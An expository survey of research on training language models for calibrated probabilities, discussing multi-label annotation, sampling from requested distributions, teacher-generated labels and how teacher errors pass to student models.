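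A project with a fixed budget has to choose between more questions and more labels per question. In *Capturing Label Distribution*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) replaced 10,000 single-label questions in a training set of 150,000 with 1,000 ChaosNLI questions that had ten labels each. On the SNLI part of the test, this reduced KL divergence from 0.547 to 0.219, while smoothing the original model's predictions reduced it only to 0.342. The change in training data also raised accuracy against the 100-annotator majority from 68.8% to 73.2%.

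With only 15,000 labels, the same exchange still improved KL divergence, but accuracy against the original SNLI labels fell from 66.8% to 62.4%. For the same total number of labels, the researchers saw no difference between using 5, 10 and 20 per question.

This comparison probably overstates the value of repeated labels. The 1,000 added questions came from the same pool of contested questions as the test set, while the 10,000 removed ones were ordinary SNLI or MNLI questions. Some of the improvement may come from training on contested questions, which would have helped even with one label per question.

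Researchers can train a model on questions with a few annotators each and test it on questions with many. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) describes models trained on individual votes from five annotators on each of 17,986 questions, and tested on separate ChaosNLI questions with 100 annotators each.

### Sampling from a requested distribution

Mathematical distributions provide unlimited training data with exact probabilities. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) used them to train 12 open models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to generate random numbers. Each prompt names a distribution and its parameters and asks for exactly one number drawn from it. The researchers trained the models on 24 families of distributions and kept 12 others for testing, including the Poisson distribution and a mixture with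 four separate peaks.

One of the two methods compared uses soft targets, which are the correct probabilities of each next token, calculated by a program. Suppose the model should output 12 with probability 0.5, 15 with probability 0.2 and 30 with probability 0.3, and each digit is one token. The first digit should be 1 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 and 5 with probability 0.29. The training loss is the KL divergence between these target probabilities and the model's own.

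With hard targets, the program draws numbers from the distribution and trains the model to predict them, as in ordinary language-model training. Over many draws, 12 appears half the time, so the model can learn the same probabilities without seeing them. This took 1,988 training steps, compared with 189 for the other method. The two methods performed similarly, with no statistically significant difference when the number of steps was equal.

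To measure the sampling error, the researchers drew 1,000 numbers per prompt, sorted them, and calculated their average distance from the corresponding quantiles of the target distribution. They divided this average by the distance between the target's 5th and 95th percentiles. On the 12 unfamiliar families, the error fell for nearly every model, typically by a factor of two to four. The fine-tuned models also did better with the least favourable of four rewordings of the prompt than the original models did with the most favourable one.

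The average distance is sensitive to extreme values. When asked for a sample from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, the original gpt-oss-20b once produced about 10³¹. Taking the median over families reduced the influence of such cases, but extreme samples still distorted the results for a few models.

The training also affected the models' answers to open-ended requests. The researchers asked each model 100 times for a random item in categories such as cities or animals. After soft-target training, the share of distinct answers from Qwen3-14B rose from 11% to 49%. The share rose significantly for 8 of the 12 models and fell for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models.

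No target probabilities were specified for requests such as naming a random city, so more varied answers are not necessarily closer to a correct distribution. More variety doesn't always make answers more useful either. On NoveltyBench, which rewards answers that are both different and good, 8 models improved, but the score of gpt-oss-20b fell from 3.79 to 2.18 even though its answers became more varied.

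The researchers asked models to write medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a known target distribution. After soft-target training, most models came closer to an even spread, but seven produced fewer valid questions.

The clearest decline was in arithmetic, where scores on the GSM8K school problems fell substantially. Most models also had their highest combined score on five general tests before the training. Larger models fared better, with Qwen3-14B rising from 0.68 to 0.72. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may make models reason less on problems that need it.

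A model that samples well from a requested distribution does not necessarily know how likely its answers are to be right, and Baldelli and colleagues say explicitly that they did not study whether it does. Their prompts supply the distribution, so a model can learn to answer "heads" 70% of the time on request and still state 99% confidence in every factual answer, including the wrong ones.

Sampling from a distribution is also different from recognising or describing one. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) tests sampling separately, with 448 tasks.

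Training on random numbers might bring models closer to producing answers in proportion to their beliefs, which is necessary for measuring confidence by agreement among samples, but Baldelli and colleagues did not test confidence on factual questions. They acknowledge that for requests like those in the training set, an ordinary random number generator is exact and uses less compute.

### Probabilities written by other models

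For everyday statements, there is usually no formula for the probability and few human ratings. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, had language models supply the missing values. Their trained model reads a short text and a statement and estimates the probability that the statement is true. They combined human ratings with generated labels for two datasets that had none:

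1. Four open models reason about the text and statement, and each gives a probability.
2. If the four estimates are close together, the researchers keep them.
3. If the estimates are far apart, another model reads the reasoning behind each one and rates its reliability from 0 to 1.
4. The training target is a weighted mixture of the estimates, with more weight on the more reliable ones.

Suppose one model outputs 0.30 and another outputs 0.80, with reliability scores of 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. If the weights are proportional to the scores, the target puts 80% of its weight near 0.30 and 20% near 0.80, with an average of 0.40.

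Adding the generated labels modestly improved a 14-billion-parameter model's performance on less familiar material. Its rank correlation with the reference probabilities rose from 0.735 to 0.789 on rewritten science questions and from 0.814 to 0.838 on texts from sources such as blogs and medical documents. The correlation stayed at 0.81 on the human ratings most similar to its training data.

Like AUROC, rank correlation doesn't measure calibration. Some of the reference probabilities also came from language models. Other tests involved picking the most plausible of two or more statements, or using the model's probabilities to choose an answer, so they too measured the order of the estimates more than their accuracy.

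The researchers tested calibration on ProtoQA, a set of common-sense questions that includes how many people gave each answer. They reported an ECE of 0.011, but no results for another model or a constant forecast for comparison. If most answers received only a few percent of the votes, predicting a few percent every time would also give a low ECE.

They also tested the model on ChaosNLI, after converting each set of votes to one probability by counting entailment as 1, neutral as 0.2 and contradiction as 0. This removes much of the information about disagreement. For example, a question gets 0.2 if everyone chooses neutral, and also if 20% of people choose entailment and 80% choose contradiction.

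None of these tests used real events. Wang and colleagues note that evaluation is straightforward when accurate probabilities are available, for instance from census data, but they did not test on any such data.

### Errors that pass from teacher to student

Researchers call a model that supplies training probabilities a teacher and the model that learns from them a student. The student minimizes log loss by matching the teacher's probabilities, which is useful when they are accurate but also makes the student copy the teacher's errors. If the true probability is 0.5 and the teacher always gives 0.3, the student gets the lowest training loss by predicting 0.3. Its KL divergence from the true distribution is then 0.087 nats, and training on more examples only brings its prediction closer to 0.3.

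Three votes from random annotators give a poor estimate for one question, but their errors go in both directions and partly cancel over many similar questions. This may be why so few labels were enough for most of the KL improvement in Kohli's experiments. Errors don't cancel this way when a teacher's probabilities are consistently too low on a whole class of questions.

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) tests this with real outcomes, using 231,521 credit card complaints to a US regulator. The task is to predict whether the customer will receive money. A student trained on the probabilities of a simple statistical model had the same decision cost as that teacher, while a student trained on the recorded outcomes had a decision cost 8% lower. High agreement with the teacher can't reveal this problem, because a student that copies the teacher perfectly also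 copies its mistakes.

Generated labels can still be the better choice when outcomes are scarce. Suppose a teacher is off by 10 percentage points, a squared error of 0.01. If the true probability is 0.5, the observed share among n similar cases has an average squared error of 0.25/n, which is larger than the teacher's error when there are fewer than 25 cases.

Some training methods combine recorded answers with probabilities from teacher models. *GLiDE* (2026), which presents a decision model, gives the recorded answer a weight of 0.3 and the teachers' probabilities a weight of 0.7. One of the teachers reasons before it answers, but the student learns to give the combined probabilities without writing out any reasoning. The paper attributes the student's calibration to these targets and applies no correction after training.

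With these weights, the best possible student reports

q = 0.3 p* + 0.7 t,

where p* is the true probability and t is the teacher's. If p* is 0.5 and the teacher says 0.7, the student will say 0.64. The recorded answers therefore remove only 30% of the teacher's error. The method could still work well if the teacher is accurate, which is plausible when the problem requires a calculation that the teacher can carry out by reasoning.

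Using several teachers helps only if they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that estimates were closer to human ratings when the models agreed, but four models that learned from similar text may agree on a wrong value. Their combined answers also may not reflect human disagreement. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research in which language models' label distributions only partly matched human ones, with differences between models.

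### How developers train decision models

It is unclear how much Jev, the best-known decision model, depends on such teachers. TypeSafe calls its training method for Jev reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, but *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of the early evidence, reports that the company has not published the architecture, training data or reward. Open projects have tried to recreate the method, but *UniJev* (2026) notes that they differ in their rewards and sources of labels, so their results don't show how Jev works.

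The review also reports that TypeSafe evaluates Jev against the average answer of two frontier models. If both models overestimate a risk, Jev will score best by overestimating it too. Independent tests with known probabilities, such as those proposed by Dai and colleagues, avoid this problem.

*Narrow Decision Models* describes a way to create training data without asking a model for labels. Its example is an office that sorts court communications. A program first chooses the facts, such as the type of document, the deadline and whether a court has issued an injunction. Fixed rules then produce the labels. For example, an injunction means an urgency of at least level 3. The program writes the text only after the labels are set.

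The labels are therefore correct for the chosen facts, provided the text expresses those facts clearly. To check this, the researchers train a classifier to recognise the type of document from each text template, and they rewrite any template it misclassifies. They also check that superficial features such as length don't reveal the label. These checks can't show that the texts resemble real court documents. A language model helped write the phrases, and no legal expert had reviewed them when the paper appeared.

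On synthetic multiple-choice questions using invented documents, the trained model had an ECE of 0.188, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.033. But the same temperature made predictions worse on public data with real sentences. For example, it raised the log loss from 0.123 to 0.232 on one set of user requests with four possible intents.

A first test on real legal documents had a different weakness. The researchers continued training on 32,000 documents labeled by a language model that their company already used to classify filings. On 9,092 new documents, the trained model agreed with that classifier 91.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.011. A much simpler method based on word counts agreed 90.2% of the time.

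The researchers state that this measures agreement with the classifier, not accuracy against human labels. The low ECE likewise shows that the model can predict how often it will match the classifier. If the classifier consistently mistakes one kind of appeal for another, a student model that copies the mistake with 99% confidence will look accurate and well calibrated. To find such errors, people would have to label a sample of the documents independently.
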